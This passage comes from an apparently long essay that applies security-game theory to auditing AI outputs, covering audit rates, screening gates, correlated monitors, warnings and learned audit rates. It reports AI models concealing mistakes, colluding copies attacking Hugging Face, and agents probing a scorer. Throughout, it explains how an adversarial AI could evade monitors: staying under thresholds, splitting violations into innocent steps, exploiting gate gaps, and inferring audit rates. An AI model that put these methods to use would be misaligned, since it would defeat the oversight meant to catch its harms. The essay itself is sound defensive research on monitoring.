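Lemieux and Abouzeid compare this with offenders who respond to policing by offending more discreetly. They cite experiments in which penalizing a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. They also describe a 2026 case in which a model in training at OpenAI left itself instructions to conceal its mistakes and often followed them. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. The experiments are more direct evidence about penalties, because the cause in the OpenAI case is unconfirmed and may have been a reward for looking successful.

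The usual reply is to keep the signals used for monitoring separate from those used for penalties. Lemieux and Abouzeid recommend "monitoring kept outside the reward calculation". For example, a team could penalize a coding agent for code that fails a security review, and read its reasoning only to look for signs of trouble. Training would then put no direct pressure on the agent to make its reasoning look innocent.

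The separation is imperfect. The same weights produce the code and the reasoning, so a penalty on one can affect the other. Developers can also accidentally undo the separation. If they adjust the training whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and stop when the alarms stop, they select for a model that doesn't set off the monitor. Keeping some detection methods entirely out of these decisions helps, and it also gives developers a test for concealment. If the audits that lead to penalties find fewer and fewer violations while the separate methods find as many as before, the system is probably hiding violations instead of avoiding them.

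Keeping some audit results out of the reward weakens deterrence, because a violation that only those audits find brings no penalty. In the running example, suppose that 20 of the 100 daily audits, spread evenly over the classes, still stop violations but don't affect the reward. The penalty needed to deter violations in every class then rises from about 26 to about 32. In training, where the team sets the penalty, this increase is small compared with the benefit of being able to tell whether the penalties work.

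## What changes when one system produces thousands of outputs?

The attacker in the running example commits one violation a day. Most security games likewise assume a single attack on a single target, which suits threats such as an airport bombing. A deployed AI system acts thousands of times a day, often in many copies at once, so it can break the rules repeatedly.

Some harms need repetition. An agent that adds a dollar to every invoice does serious damage only after thousands of invoices, while one that deletes a company's only backup does it in a single act. The blog post *low stakes alignment* describes how a situation could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. But repetition also gives the auditor many chances to notice the harm instead of one.

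### The chance of catching at least one violation

Let *p* be the audit rate and *q* the chance that an audit recognizes a violation. The auditor catches any one violation with probability *pq* and misses it with probability 1 − *pq*. If there are *m* violations and the auditor's chances of catching them are independent, the probability of missing all of them is (1 − *pq*)^*m*. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

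1 − (1 − *pq*)^*m*.

Suppose the attacker in the running example puts 25 violations into data analyses, which the team audits at a rate of 9.1%. Each violation has a 91% chance of escaping an audit, but if reviewers recognize every violation they audit (*q* = 1), the team has a 91% chance of catching at least one. If reviewers recognize only half, this falls to 69%.

Catching one violation doesn't undo the others. On average the team catches about two of the 25, and the remaining 23 do about 91 units of harm. Detection helps much more if the violations come one after another and the first catch ends the series, because the team then removes the agent's permissions or retrains it. With *q* equal to 1, an attacker who keeps going in a class with harm *v* does on average

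*v* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

units of harm before the first catch. That is 5.7 for merges and 40 for analyses. For emails there is no limit, because the team never audits them.

The best audit rates for a single violation can therefore be very bad for repeated violations. The table compares four ways of using the same 100 audits.

| Policy | Merges | Analyses | Emails | Worst-case harm, one violation | Worst-case harm before first catch |
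|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for one violation | 63.6% | 9.1% | 0% | 3.64 | Unlimited |
| Same, with a 1% floor on emails | 63.2% | 8.0% | 1% | 3.68 | 99 |
| Same rate for everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9.0 | 90 |
| Best for repeated violations | 27.9% | 13.4% | 3.7% | 7.2 | 26 |

The 1% floor hardly affects an attacker with one violation to commit, but it limits what a patient one can do. The rates in the last row are the same ones that deterred every violation at a penalty of about 26. They match because a caught attacker now loses everything it could still have gained, which is worth about 26 at these rates.

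The last column assumes that each audit result arrives before the next violation. If results take a week, the attacker can keep committing violations for a week before anybody acts. Waiting for more evidence has a similar drawback. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) considers an overseer who reviews an agent's tasks in blocks and restricts its access if any task in the block looks bad. A longer block makes detection more likely but delays the penalty, which weakens deterrence if the agent discounts later losses. For example, with a 40% chance of detection per task and a 10% discount for each task's delay, blocks of three or four tasks deter best. Longer blocks also make a false alarm more likely for an honest agent.

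### Why 3,000 audits can be enough

When violations make up a fixed share of outputs, the number of audits needed to detect them doesn't depend on the total number of outputs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to check companies that sell access to language models. A dishonest provider might run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, run the right model at lower numerical precision, or bill for more text than the model generated. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, sends random queries, and demands a proof of how the provider computed each answer.

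In their example, the provider cheats on 10% of queries and an audit recognizes only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so the number needed for a 95% chance of detection is

log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000.

This is the same calculation from the auditor's side. If the provider answers ten times as many queries, 3,000 audits cover a tenth of the share they did before, but there are also ten times as many dishonest answers to find, so the chance of detection stays about the same. In both versions of the calculation, a 95% chance of detection requires *p* × *q* × *m* to be about 3 when the chance of catching each violation is small.

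In tests with four models, proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it. A provider that answers a billion queries a day could still produce 3,000 proofs.

The 95% figure also assumes that audits never raise a false alarm. Guo and colleagues saw none in their tests of only a few thousand queries, so they used a statistical model to estimate that false alarms occur at most once in 100,000 audits. To protect honest providers, they propose tolerating up to three alarms a day. Under that rule, a day of 3,000 audits has at least a 0.3 probability of exposing a dishonest provider. If the days are independent, the provider's chance of going undetected for 30 days is below 1 in 40,000.

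The result assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor's queries from anyone else's, and that the provider must cheat on at least 10% of queries because cheating less often would save too little money. Both assumptions limit how far the result applies to AI outputs. An AI system has no such minimum rate for breaking a rule. If one output in 10,000 violates the rule, the number of audits needed rises from 3,000 to about three million.

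### One rare act

For a single violation, the detection formula reduces to *pq*, and sampling at random from all outputs will rarely catch it. In the running example, auditing a random 10% of all outputs catches at least one of 25 violations in analyses with probability 0.93, slightly better than the equilibrium rates. But it catches a single bad merge only 10% of the time, compared with 64% under the equilibrium. A team that judged its audits by how reliably they detect repeated violations might conclude that uniform sampling was good enough.

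*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) points out that one observed run is a single draw from a distribution. Testing in advance can therefore miss a rare act by an agent, just as it can miss a rare fault in a checkpoint.

Allocating audits by harm matters most at this scale. Suppose five of the 1,000 daily outputs could each do 1,000 units of harm. Treating them as a separate class in the calculation gives them an audit rate of 99.6%, or about five audits a day. This raises the worst-case harm only from 3.64 to 3.68, whereas uniform sampling at 10% would leave it at 900.

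Once the team audits nearly every output in such a class, most of the remaining risk comes from *q*. If reviewers miss one violation in ten, the expected harm from an attack on this class is about 100, however many audits remain for other classes. A second reviewer for those five outputs would reduce that harm far more than auditing five more merges. If the second reviewer also misses one in ten, independently of the first, the expected harm falls to about 10.

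### Reviewers and copies that fail together

Two reviewers are rarely independent, especially if both are language models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) borrows a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* reviewers with correlation *ρ* between their mistakes are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. If a weakness in a shared underlying model makes all of them miss 5% of violations, adding more reviewers based on that model can't bring the miss rate below 5%. The two independent reviewers in the last example miss only 1%.

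*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) takes a similar lesson from distributed computing, where engineers ask which parts of a system can fail together instead of how many can fail. In one example, an agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Three monitors that all rely on the invoice could approve the same forgery, while a monitor that checks the supplier's own portal might not.

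Shared blind spots also make the detection formula overestimate the chance of catching a violation. Suppose reviewers recognize half of all disguises, and the system uses the same disguise for all 25 violations in the analyses. The reviewers will recognize either every violation they audit or none of them. The probability of catching at least one is 0.45 instead of 0.69, and it can't rise above 0.5 even if there are thousands of violations.

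Correlation between copies of a model causes a different problem. Suppose 1,000 copies each produce one output a day, and an auditor checks 10% of the outputs. If each copy violates independently on 1% of days, the auditor will catch a violation on about 63% of days. If instead all the copies violate in response to the same trigger, which appears on 1% of days, the average number of violations is the same, but most days have none. The auditor has a 55% chance of seeing 60 clean days in a row. When the trigger appears, the auditor is almost certain to catch something, but about 900 violations get through.

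Copies can also influence one another. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work independently on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 found one another on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. An auditor who treated each agent's transcript as a separate case would have badly underestimated how quickly violations could spread.

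Random audits are still useful. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that they make coordination harder to sustain because no agent can be sure when an audit will come. It also suggests auditing entire interaction histories and replaying episodes with some communication removed to see whether the agents still coordinate. Correlation can also help the auditor, because copies with the same weights probably share a fault, so one confirmed violation is a reason to stop all of them.

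### Several attacks in one game

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011), in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, let the attacker strike several targets at once. Each target is worth the same as in a game with a single attack, and each player's total payoff is the sum over targets. The attacker therefore chooses the targets with the highest expected payoffs, up to the number it can attack.

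Even this small change can alter the best audit rates. In the coding example with three changes a day, suppose the attacker can plant flaws in two of them. At the old audit rates of 62.5% for the login code and 37.5% for the feature, the attacker targets both, and the expected loss is 6.25. At 70% and 30%, the login code is worth no more to the attacker than the unaudited documentation. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it plants the flaws in the feature and the documentation, and the expected loss falls to 3.8.

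In the running example, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the best audit rates don't change until the attacker commits more than 440 violations a day. Similarly, in Von Stengel's sequential game, the inspector's best strategy depends on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side is planning.

When the two sides' payoffs differ, ORIGAMI's rule of lowering the attacker's best payoff can fail. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gives the simplest case, with two targets, two attacks and one defensive resource. The attacker will strike both targets whatever the defender does, so the defender should protect the target where protection most reduces its own losses, even if protecting the other would hurt the attacker more.

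With several attacks, it also matters more whether the attacker can observe the audit rates. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that when there is one attack and each audit covers one target, the best rates to commit to are also equilibrium rates when the attacker can't see them. With two attacks, this is not always true. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one resource and the attacker has two. The defender loses 11 if a sensitive target is attacked, or 10 if that target is covered. For each of two other targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked, or nothing if it is covered.

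A defender who publicly commits to audit rates covers the sensitive target two-thirds of the time. Covering it reduces the loss from an attack there by only 1, but leads the attacker to strike the other two targets instead, and the expected loss is 5. If the attacker can't see the rates, the defender can't use them to influence where it strikes. In equilibrium, the defender leaves the sensitive target uncovered, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss is 12.5. Publishing audit rates is therefore most valuable for outputs where an audit comes too late to prevent much of the harm.

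The calculation becomes harder too. Korzhyk and colleagues have an efficient method for the case where the attacker can't observe the rates, which starts with no defensive resources and adds them gradually while keeping the game in equilibrium, but they prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016) specifies that this problem is only weakly NP-hard, so a method that is fast when the payoffs are modest whole numbers may still exist. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that the reverse is true in ordinary two-player games, where commitment is the easier problem. A team with three classes of output can try many combinations of rates instead.

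### Violations in small steps

All these results assume that harm adds up across targets. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, object that this ignores dependencies between targets. Suppose two code changes do harm only in combination, but an audit of either one would expose the plan. If the auditor checks each change independently with probability 50%, the plan succeeds a quarter of the time. If the auditor instead always checks exactly one, chosen at random, each change is still audited half the time, but the plan never succeeds. When harm isn't additive, then, audit rates alone don't determine how good a policy is, and *Additive Security Games* cites proofs that finding the equilibrium is NP-hard in general.

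Splitting a violation into steps doesn't always help the attacker, because each step is another chance of being caught. At an audit rate of 9.1%, a violation that reviewers always recognize when they audit it has a 91% chance of escaping. If it is split into ten steps that reviewers each recognize 10% of the time, the chance that all ten escape is almost the same. As a rough rule, splitting a violation into ten steps helps the attacker only if reviewers are less than a tenth as likely to recognize each step as they are to recognize the whole violation.

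If each step looks completely innocent on its own, the chance *q* that auditing one step reveals a problem is zero, so auditing single steps will never find anything. If a reviewer has to see two particular steps to understand what is going on, auditing each step independently at a rate of 9.1% will cover both less than 1% of the time. If both steps are in the same session, auditing whole sessions at the same rate raises this to 9.1%, although each audit takes longer.

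An automated reviewer can also add up weak signs of trouble over a session and raise an alarm when the total gets too high. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, a rule like this made eight of the 59 detections in one automated audit and raised one false alarm.

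## Should cheap screening come before costly review?

In the policies so far, the team knows only an output's class when it decides whether to audit it. Companies can usually learn more with little effort. A program can search every code change for risky commands, or a small language model can skim every transcript, so that reviewers start with whatever looks suspicious. This helps a lot against careless mistakes and clumsy attacks. But if an adversary knows how the screen works, screening can leave the team worse off than having no screen, unless the team also audits some outputs that pass the screen.

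### Adding a screen to the game

Liu and Shen (2026), in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, give the auditor two budgets, one for quick investigations and one for full audits. An investigation is more likely to turn up a clue at the target the attacker has struck, but it can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The auditor first announces each target's chance of being investigated and its chance of being audited with and without a clue. The attacker studies these probabilities and picks a target before the auditor starts investigating.

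A complete plan would have to cover every combination of clues, and 50 targets have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Liu and Shen therefore consider only plans in which the decision to audit a target depends only on the result at that target. This restriction may give up some value, but it makes the plan short enough to calculate and easy to carry out. They prove that auditing every target with a clue is optimal among these plans, so the auditor only has to decide how often to audit the others.

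Let *s* be the chance that the screen flags a violation, and *r* the audit rate for unflagged outputs. If the team screens a whole class and audits everything flagged, it audits an output that contains a violation with probability

*c* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*.

In the running example, holding the attacker's payoff to *u* in a class with harm *v* still requires *c* = 1 − *u*/*v*. The audit rate for unflagged outputs is therefore

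*r* = (*c* − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If this comes out negative, the screen catches more than it needs to, and the team can screen only part of the class.

Suppose a screen costs almost nothing to run and flags 70% of violations and 5% of clean outputs. Screening the merges and analyses produces about 25 flags a day. The team audits every flagged output, which leaves 75 audits a day for unflagged ones. The best audit rates for unflagged outputs are 61.7% for merges and 4.3% for analyses, and the worst-case harm falls from 3.64 to 1.15. In total, the team still audits about 64 merges and 36 analyses a day. Without the screen, reducing the worst-case harm to 1.15 would take about 374 audits a day.

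In the general game, the costs of investigations and audits differ between targets, so the auditor also has to decide where to investigate. For each target the attacker might choose, Liu and Shen's algorithm guesses a payoff for the attacker and finds the plan that enforces it with the smallest audit budget. Lowering the payoff never reduces the budget needed, so the algorithm can find the lowest payoff the budget allows by repeatedly halving the range of guesses. Each guess leads to a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

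The auditor does not need to investigate the target it expects the attacker to choose. An investigation is useful because it saves audits on clean targets, and in equilibrium that target is never clean. With 1,000 outputs, this exempts only one, and an auditor unsure of the attacker's choice would have no reason to exempt any.

Liu and Shen tested the method on randomly generated games, averaging the results of 100 games for each setting. In one test with 50 targets, the audit budget was 5 and the investigation budget was 0.1, or 2% as much. They graph the gains and describe them as significant when investigations are cheap and accurate. In another test, they measured how large a budget the one-stage game would need to do equally well. With an audit budget of 1 and investigation budgets from 0.01 to 0.05, the savings were well above the cost of the investigations at every level of accuracy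 they tried. This test is more convincing because it counts the cost of screening. But the clue probabilities were inputs to these games, so the tests can't show how accurate a real screen would be.

### A screen for agents' actions

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* tested a screening step on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which agents use a command line, files, a web browser and a chat with simulated colleagues. The screen, called a gate, is a set of fixed rules. Some rules check a single action, such as a file edit, and others detect a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and later sending something out. When a rule is triggered, a language model audits the action before it takes effect, with the agent's earlier steps as context.

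The same language model also wrote the rules. Over five rounds, it examined the harmful runs the system had missed and the safe runs it had wrongly flagged, then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions. The test covered 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs, on tasks not used in the tuning.

| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
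| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned gate cut the number of audits by about 71% and missed seven more unsafe runs overall. It also halved the false alarms, though the revised instructions may have caused part of that drop.

Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated system missed. In five of them, the auditor looked at the relevant actions but judged them too leniently. In the other five, the gate skipped the action that mattered: a software upgrade, a command outside the gate's keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks. The benchmark records a click as the number of an element on the page, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked.

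The detection rates need some caution because the study counted refusals as detections. The auditing model's provider refused some requests because the traces contained harmful material, and 14 of the gated system's 59 detections rest on such a refusal alone. Without refusal-only detections, the gated system's detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, and full auditing's as low as 64.2%. Treating refusals as alarms is sensible in practice, but a refusal is little evidence of how well the auditor understands what it reads.

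The runs were also recorded from agents that had never encountered this gate, so the five skipped actions got past it by chance. An agent that knew the gate's rules could choose such actions on purpose.

### When the adversary knows the screen

In Liu and Shen's model, the attacker can move to a target where clues are rarer but cannot make a clue less likely at the target it has chosen. Real adversaries often can, for example by keeping a suspicion score below the cut-off or by clicking a button instead of typing a command that would trigger the gate. If a violation is built to pass the screen, *s* is zero, and only the random audits of unflagged outputs can catch it.

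The table gives the worst-case harm in the running example for the screen with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Policy | Ordinary violation | Violation built to pass the screen |
|---|---|---|
| No screen, 100 audits | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Flagged outputs only, 25 audits | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| Flagged outputs plus random audits, 100 audits | 1.15 | 3.83 |

Auditing only what the screen flags does better against ordinary violations than the original policy, with a quarter of the audits. But an adversary who can get past the screen can put a violation in a merge and succeed every time, because unflagged merges are never audited. A manager looking at the results would see 75 fewer audits and no sign of these violations.

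With the random audits, the same adversary can do 3.83 units of harm, barely more than without a screen. The screen takes 25 audits a day away from unflagged outputs, which is all the team loses if the screen is useless. If the screen works, the harm falls by more than two-thirds. This seems a very good trade, and the team can make it without knowing whether its adversary understands the screen.

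The random audit rate for each class has to depend on how much harm that class can do, as with any other audits. Spreading the 75 random audits evenly over the unflagged merges and analyses would audit about 16% of each, and a merge built to pass the screen would then do 8.4 units of expected harm.

Adding random audits to the gate on agents' actions would take little extra work. In an average run, the gate skips roughly 5.8 of the 8.15 actions that full auditing covers. Auditing a tenth of the skipped actions would raise the number of audits per run from 2.33 to about 2.9, which is 36% of the number under full auditing. Like other random audits, these would be much better at exposing an agent that used the same gap every day than at stopping one disastrous act.

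Auditing unflagged outputs also lets the team estimate how many faults its screen misses. Suppose that in a month the audits find 20 faults among flagged outputs and two more in a random tenth of the unflagged ones. The best estimate is then that the screen missed about 20 faults, or half the total. A team that audits only flagged outputs can't make this estimate, and if it retrains the screen on its audit results, the new training data will include only the kinds of fault the screen already finds. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) describe a similar loop in *Dynamic Monitoring*, where an inspector decides when and how intensively to monitor.

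### When flags outnumber reviewers

Screening saves work only if it raises few false alarms. Even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, at least 24 of the 25 daily flags in the running example are false, because only one output in 1,000 contains a violation. The rate may not stay that low when the tasks change. On the gate study's separate validation runs, the tuned system detected 78% of unsafe runs but flagged 24.2% of safe ones, twice as many as before tuning.

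If a screen with those rates checks all 1,000 outputs, it raises about 242 flags a day, but reviewers can audit only 100 outputs. If they pick from the flags at random, they audit 41% of them and catch a bad merge only 32% of the time. The worst-case harm is then 6.8, nearly twice what it was with no screen. Auditing the roughly 24 flagged merges first would reduce the harm from an ordinary bad merge to 2.2, but no audits would remain for unflagged outputs, so an adversary who can pass the screen would still get a bad merge through every time.

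Better detection doesn't necessarily solve this. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that profits from harmful conduct. When the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct into a new form that the regulator has to detect again. Because penalties are capped, the game has three kinds of equilibrium: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until the regulator recognizes what it is doing, or it redesigns its conduct indefinitely.

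More AI monitoring can make the firm stop once caught instead of endlessly redesigning its violations, but only if the investment passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the regulator detects more violations but the firm replaces them with new ones, so the workload can grow without total harm falling. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. Jin and colleagues find that when the people who review what the AI flags are already at full capacity, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

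This is a theoretical result about firms, which can calculate whether redesign is profitable. The nearest case in AI auditing is probably a malicious user who rewords a forbidden request each time the screen blocks it. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article with a similar framework, extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where such evasion is common. It emphasizes how quickly an agency learns to recognize a new form of the same conduct. For an AI auditor, that would mean adding a rule to the screen within hours of each confirmed violation, so that a rewording stops working before the user has gained enough from it to justify the effort.

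A team can get a rough warning of congestion by comparing the number of flags with the number of violations that audits confirm. If flags double but confirmed violations don't change, the extra flags are taking time from other audits. The team should then narrow the screen or apply it to fewer classes before it hires more reviewers.

### Warning instead of auditing

A flag can trigger a warning instead of leading straight to an audit. A warning takes almost no resources and may persuade a violator to stop. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies such warnings at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff have broad access to patients' records and some may look up people they know. When a request seems suspicious, the system can warn that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed. Auditors then check some of the suspicious accesses at the end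 of the day.

The warning works by concentrating the threat of an audit. For example, one type of alert occurs when an employee opens the record of a patient with the same last name. In the study's payoffs, which follow an expert's advice, a snooper gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does. The hospital loses 400 from a missed violation and gains 100 from a caught one. Auditing one in six of these alerts would reduce the snooper's expected gain to zero. If the hospital can audit only 10% and gives no warnings, the snooper gains 160 on average and so goes ahead, and the hospital loses 350 on average.

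Now suppose the hospital warns 60% of these requests at random and uses all its audits on them. One in six warned accesses then gets an audit, which is just enough to make a snooper quit. The other 40% go through with no warning and no audit. The hospital's expected loss falls from 350 to 160, with no additional audits. The snooper's expected payoff is still 160, because a warned snooper expects to gain nothing by either continuing or quitting.

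Warning every request would fail because the audit rate after a warning would be 10% again, and snoopers would ignore the message. Warnings also work only if attackers face a penalty when caught. In the running example, a caught attacker loses nothing, so going ahead is always better than quitting if there is any chance of success.

Honest employees see the warnings too. In the hospital's logs, 18.6% of users who got a warning gave up on the request, and some of them presumably needed the record. Yan and colleagues subtract a penalty for each such case. They prove that the best policy is to warn only about the type of alert the attacker would choose, and to send no warnings if the penalty for scaring off honest users is too high.

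They tested the policy on about 10.75 million accesses from 56 working days in 2017, which set off roughly 460 alerts a day, of seven types. For each of 15 test days, they used the previous 41 days to forecast how many alerts were still to come. The first comparison policy was an ordinary security game solved at the end of the day. The second updated the audit rates after every alert but sent no warnings. It did about as well as the first, so updating alone added little. The next table shows how much warnings improved the hospital's expected payoff over the second policy. The reserve is a share of the audit budget kept for people who quit and try again.

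| Audits per day | Cost of 1 per honest user scared off, 1% reserve | Cost of 10, 5% reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

The test used real alerts but a hypothetical snooper. The improvements are the model's predictions for a single, perfectly rational attacker with the assumed payoffs, and nobody observed whether actual snoopers quit when warned. The logs are better evidence on practical matters such as the number of alerts and the share of users who give up. The calculation took 0.06 seconds per alert, so users wouldn't notice a delay.

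The policy has a weakness similar to a fixed screen's, since a snooper who sees no warning is safe. A snooper could quit whenever a warning appears and try again until none does. Yan and colleagues answer that quitting attracts attention, and they use the reserve to investigate repeated attempts. This works for employees with personal accounts. An AI agent that runs in thousands of copies could make each attempt from a different session, so the company would have to count attempts across all sessions.

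Another remedy is to audit some unwarned requests. In *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games*, Chen, Hu and Jiang object that earlier models assume too much knowledge of the attacker, and one version of their model includes a lower but positive audit rate when there is no warning. In the last-name example, if the hospital audits 5% of unwarned requests within the same budget, it can warn on only about 43% of requests instead of 60%, and its expected loss rises from 160 to 214. That is still far below 350, and a snooper who waits for an unwarned request can no longer be sure of avoiding an audit.

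## What changes when the AI learns how often each kind of output is audited?

Security games usually assume that the attacker knows the audit rates. An AI system could come to act on these rates without anyone telling it, or it could never learn them while it is in use. The best audit policy sometimes depends on which is true.

### How a model could pick up the rates

Training is the most direct way for a model to adapt to audit rates. In any one attempt, the model either receives a penalty or doesn't, and it never sees the audit rate itself. But the small changes from many thousands of attempts add up, and their combined effect depends on the average reward. Violating stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty outweighs the gain, and *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds that any difference in effort between violating and complying shifts this threshold. A model whose violations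 lose reward on average in code merges but gain it in emails will drift toward violating in emails, much as if it had read the audit policy, even if it never represents the audit rate as a probability.

During training, the model learns how likely a violation is to be penalized, which can be much less than the audit rate. If reviewers audit half of all merges but recognize only one in five of the violations they review, the model adapts to a 10% chance of a penalty.

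A released model with fixed weights can still learn from experience if it keeps notes between sessions, which could record which of its outputs drew a reviewer's comment. It would notice large differences quickly. At the running example's equilibrium rates (63.6% for merges, 9.1% for analyses), it would see about six audits in ten merges and about one in ten analyses. Low rates take longer to learn. An agent would need to see about 74 emails go unaudited before it could rule out a 4% rate with 95% confidence, although copies that share their notes would need much less time. If the agent can see every audit, it can learn all this from honest work. A team can slow the process by storing the results of clean audits where the agent can't read them, so that it learns only from its violations.

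An AI can learn audit rates fastest from documents. A published policy, a handbook for reviewers or the settings of the program that selects outputs may be among the files an agent reads, or may end up in the training data of a later model. The AI could then learn from one sentence what it would otherwise need thousands of violations to find out, though the sentence might be out of date. Kim and colleagues expect parts of an audit policy to be learnable in practice, such as which samples or annotators tend to get rechecked. AI systems may also look for such information. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents in that attack seemed to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

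### Rare audits teach slowly

At an audit rate of 4%, only about one violation in 25 is penalized, and the rest keep their full reward. If a round of training contains ten violations, audits have a 66% chance of missing all of them, in which case the round makes violations more likely. The penalty has to be large enough to undo several such rounds, and the training method has to preserve the penalty's size, which the standard form of GRPO does not do.

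Suppose the model gains 1 from each violation and forfeits 27 when caught. At a 4% audit rate, it loses an average of 0.08 per violation. But individual results vary so much that it would take about 17,500 violations for the average to fall clearly below zero (by two standard errors). With a 40% audit rate and a forfeit of 2.7, the average loss is the same, but about 1,100 violations would be enough.

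An agent that calculates its expected payoff would treat frequent audits with light penalties the same as rare audits with heavy ones, provided the expected penalty is equal. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), the chance of detection and the penalty affect the agent only through their product. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested whether this holds for language models trained by reinforcement learning. It tried both policies at the same expected penalty, with random audits, in separate runs of 600 training steps. Two AI judges then compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers before this training.

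Frequent audits worked better. The share of comparisons that the trained model won rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with an uncertainty interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Audits also supply better feedback, which could explain some of the gain, but a control suggested that most of it came from deterrence. The effect is modest, and the experiment measured the quality of the answers rather than the number of violations. Still, the result is direct evidence that a learned adversary needn't respond to a penalty as a calculating one would. One possible reason is the slow learning shown in the numerical example.

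The experiment also tested targeted audits of answers whose disagreement score crossed a threshold. The overall audit rate rose during training, whereas a best-responding attacker would have learned to stay below the threshold. Any avoidance was confined to scores near the threshold. Targeted audits led to a win rate of 73.1%, while random audits of 20% of answers led to 71.4% and took 2.4 times as many calls to the expensive scorer. Because training lasted only 600 steps, these results may not show what a longer run or a more capable model would learn.

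### When hiding the rates gains nothing

A team often can't benefit from keeping its audit rates secret from an AI that reasons well.

In the running example, the expected harm at equilibrium is 3.64 whether or not the attacker knows the audit rates. The team's equilibrium rates hold the harm to 3.64 wherever the violation is. An attacker that can't see the rates can still guarantee this much expected harm by putting the violation in a merge with probability 1/11 and in an analysis with probability 10/11. Without audits, the expected harm from this strategy would be 50/11, or about 4.55. Auditing all 100 merges lowers this by 10 × 1/11, and spending the same 100 audits on the 400 analyses lowers it by 4 × 10/11 × 1/4, which is the same amount. Any split of the 100 audits between merges and analyses therefore leaves the harm at 3.64.

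This is a general property of zero-sum games, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* extends part of it to games where the two sides value targets differently. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. If there is only one attack, the defender still ranks its policies the same way after the attacker's probability of choosing each target is adjusted. The best hidden audit rates are therefore the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff, as in a zero-sum game. If there are several equilibria, the defender can use its part of any of them without knowing which one the attacker chose.

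When one review covers several outputs, the best audit rates to commit to are still among the equilibrium rates for the case where the AI can't see them, as long as the reviewer can also choose to review any subset of those outputs.

Even when the audit rates are the same, the expected loss can depend on whether the attacker sees them. In the coding example, the reviewer audits the login code at 62.5% and the feature at 37.5% in both cases. When the attacker can see the rates, it attacks the feature and the expected loss is 2.5. When the rates are hidden, the reviewer loses the benefit of commitment, because an attacker that always chose the feature would give the reviewer a reason to move audits there. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore attacks the login code 29% of the time, and the expected loss rises to 2.86.

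The condition about parts of a set can fail when a review covers a whole session. In one of the paper's examples, adapted here to AI outputs, a reviewer can open one of two sessions. The first contains outputs A and B, and the second contains nothing that would tempt the attacker.

| Output | Defender, audited | Defender, not audited | Attacker, audited | Attacker, not audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
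| A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |

The defender much prefers an attack on A. If the reviewer publicly commits to opening each session half the time, A and B are both worth 3.5 to the attacker. Assuming the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, it chooses A, and the defender gets 9.5. If the rates are hidden, the reviewer has no reason to open a session that nobody will attack, so it always opens the first session. The attacker expects this and chooses B, so the defender gets −2.

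The problem would disappear if the reviewer could audit B without auditing A. A program can do this easily, but a person who has opened the transcript would have to ignore any violation in A, and the attacker would have to believe that they would. The paper raises the same difficulty about air marshals who fly part of a tour as ordinary passengers, since few hijackers would expect them to stay in their seats.

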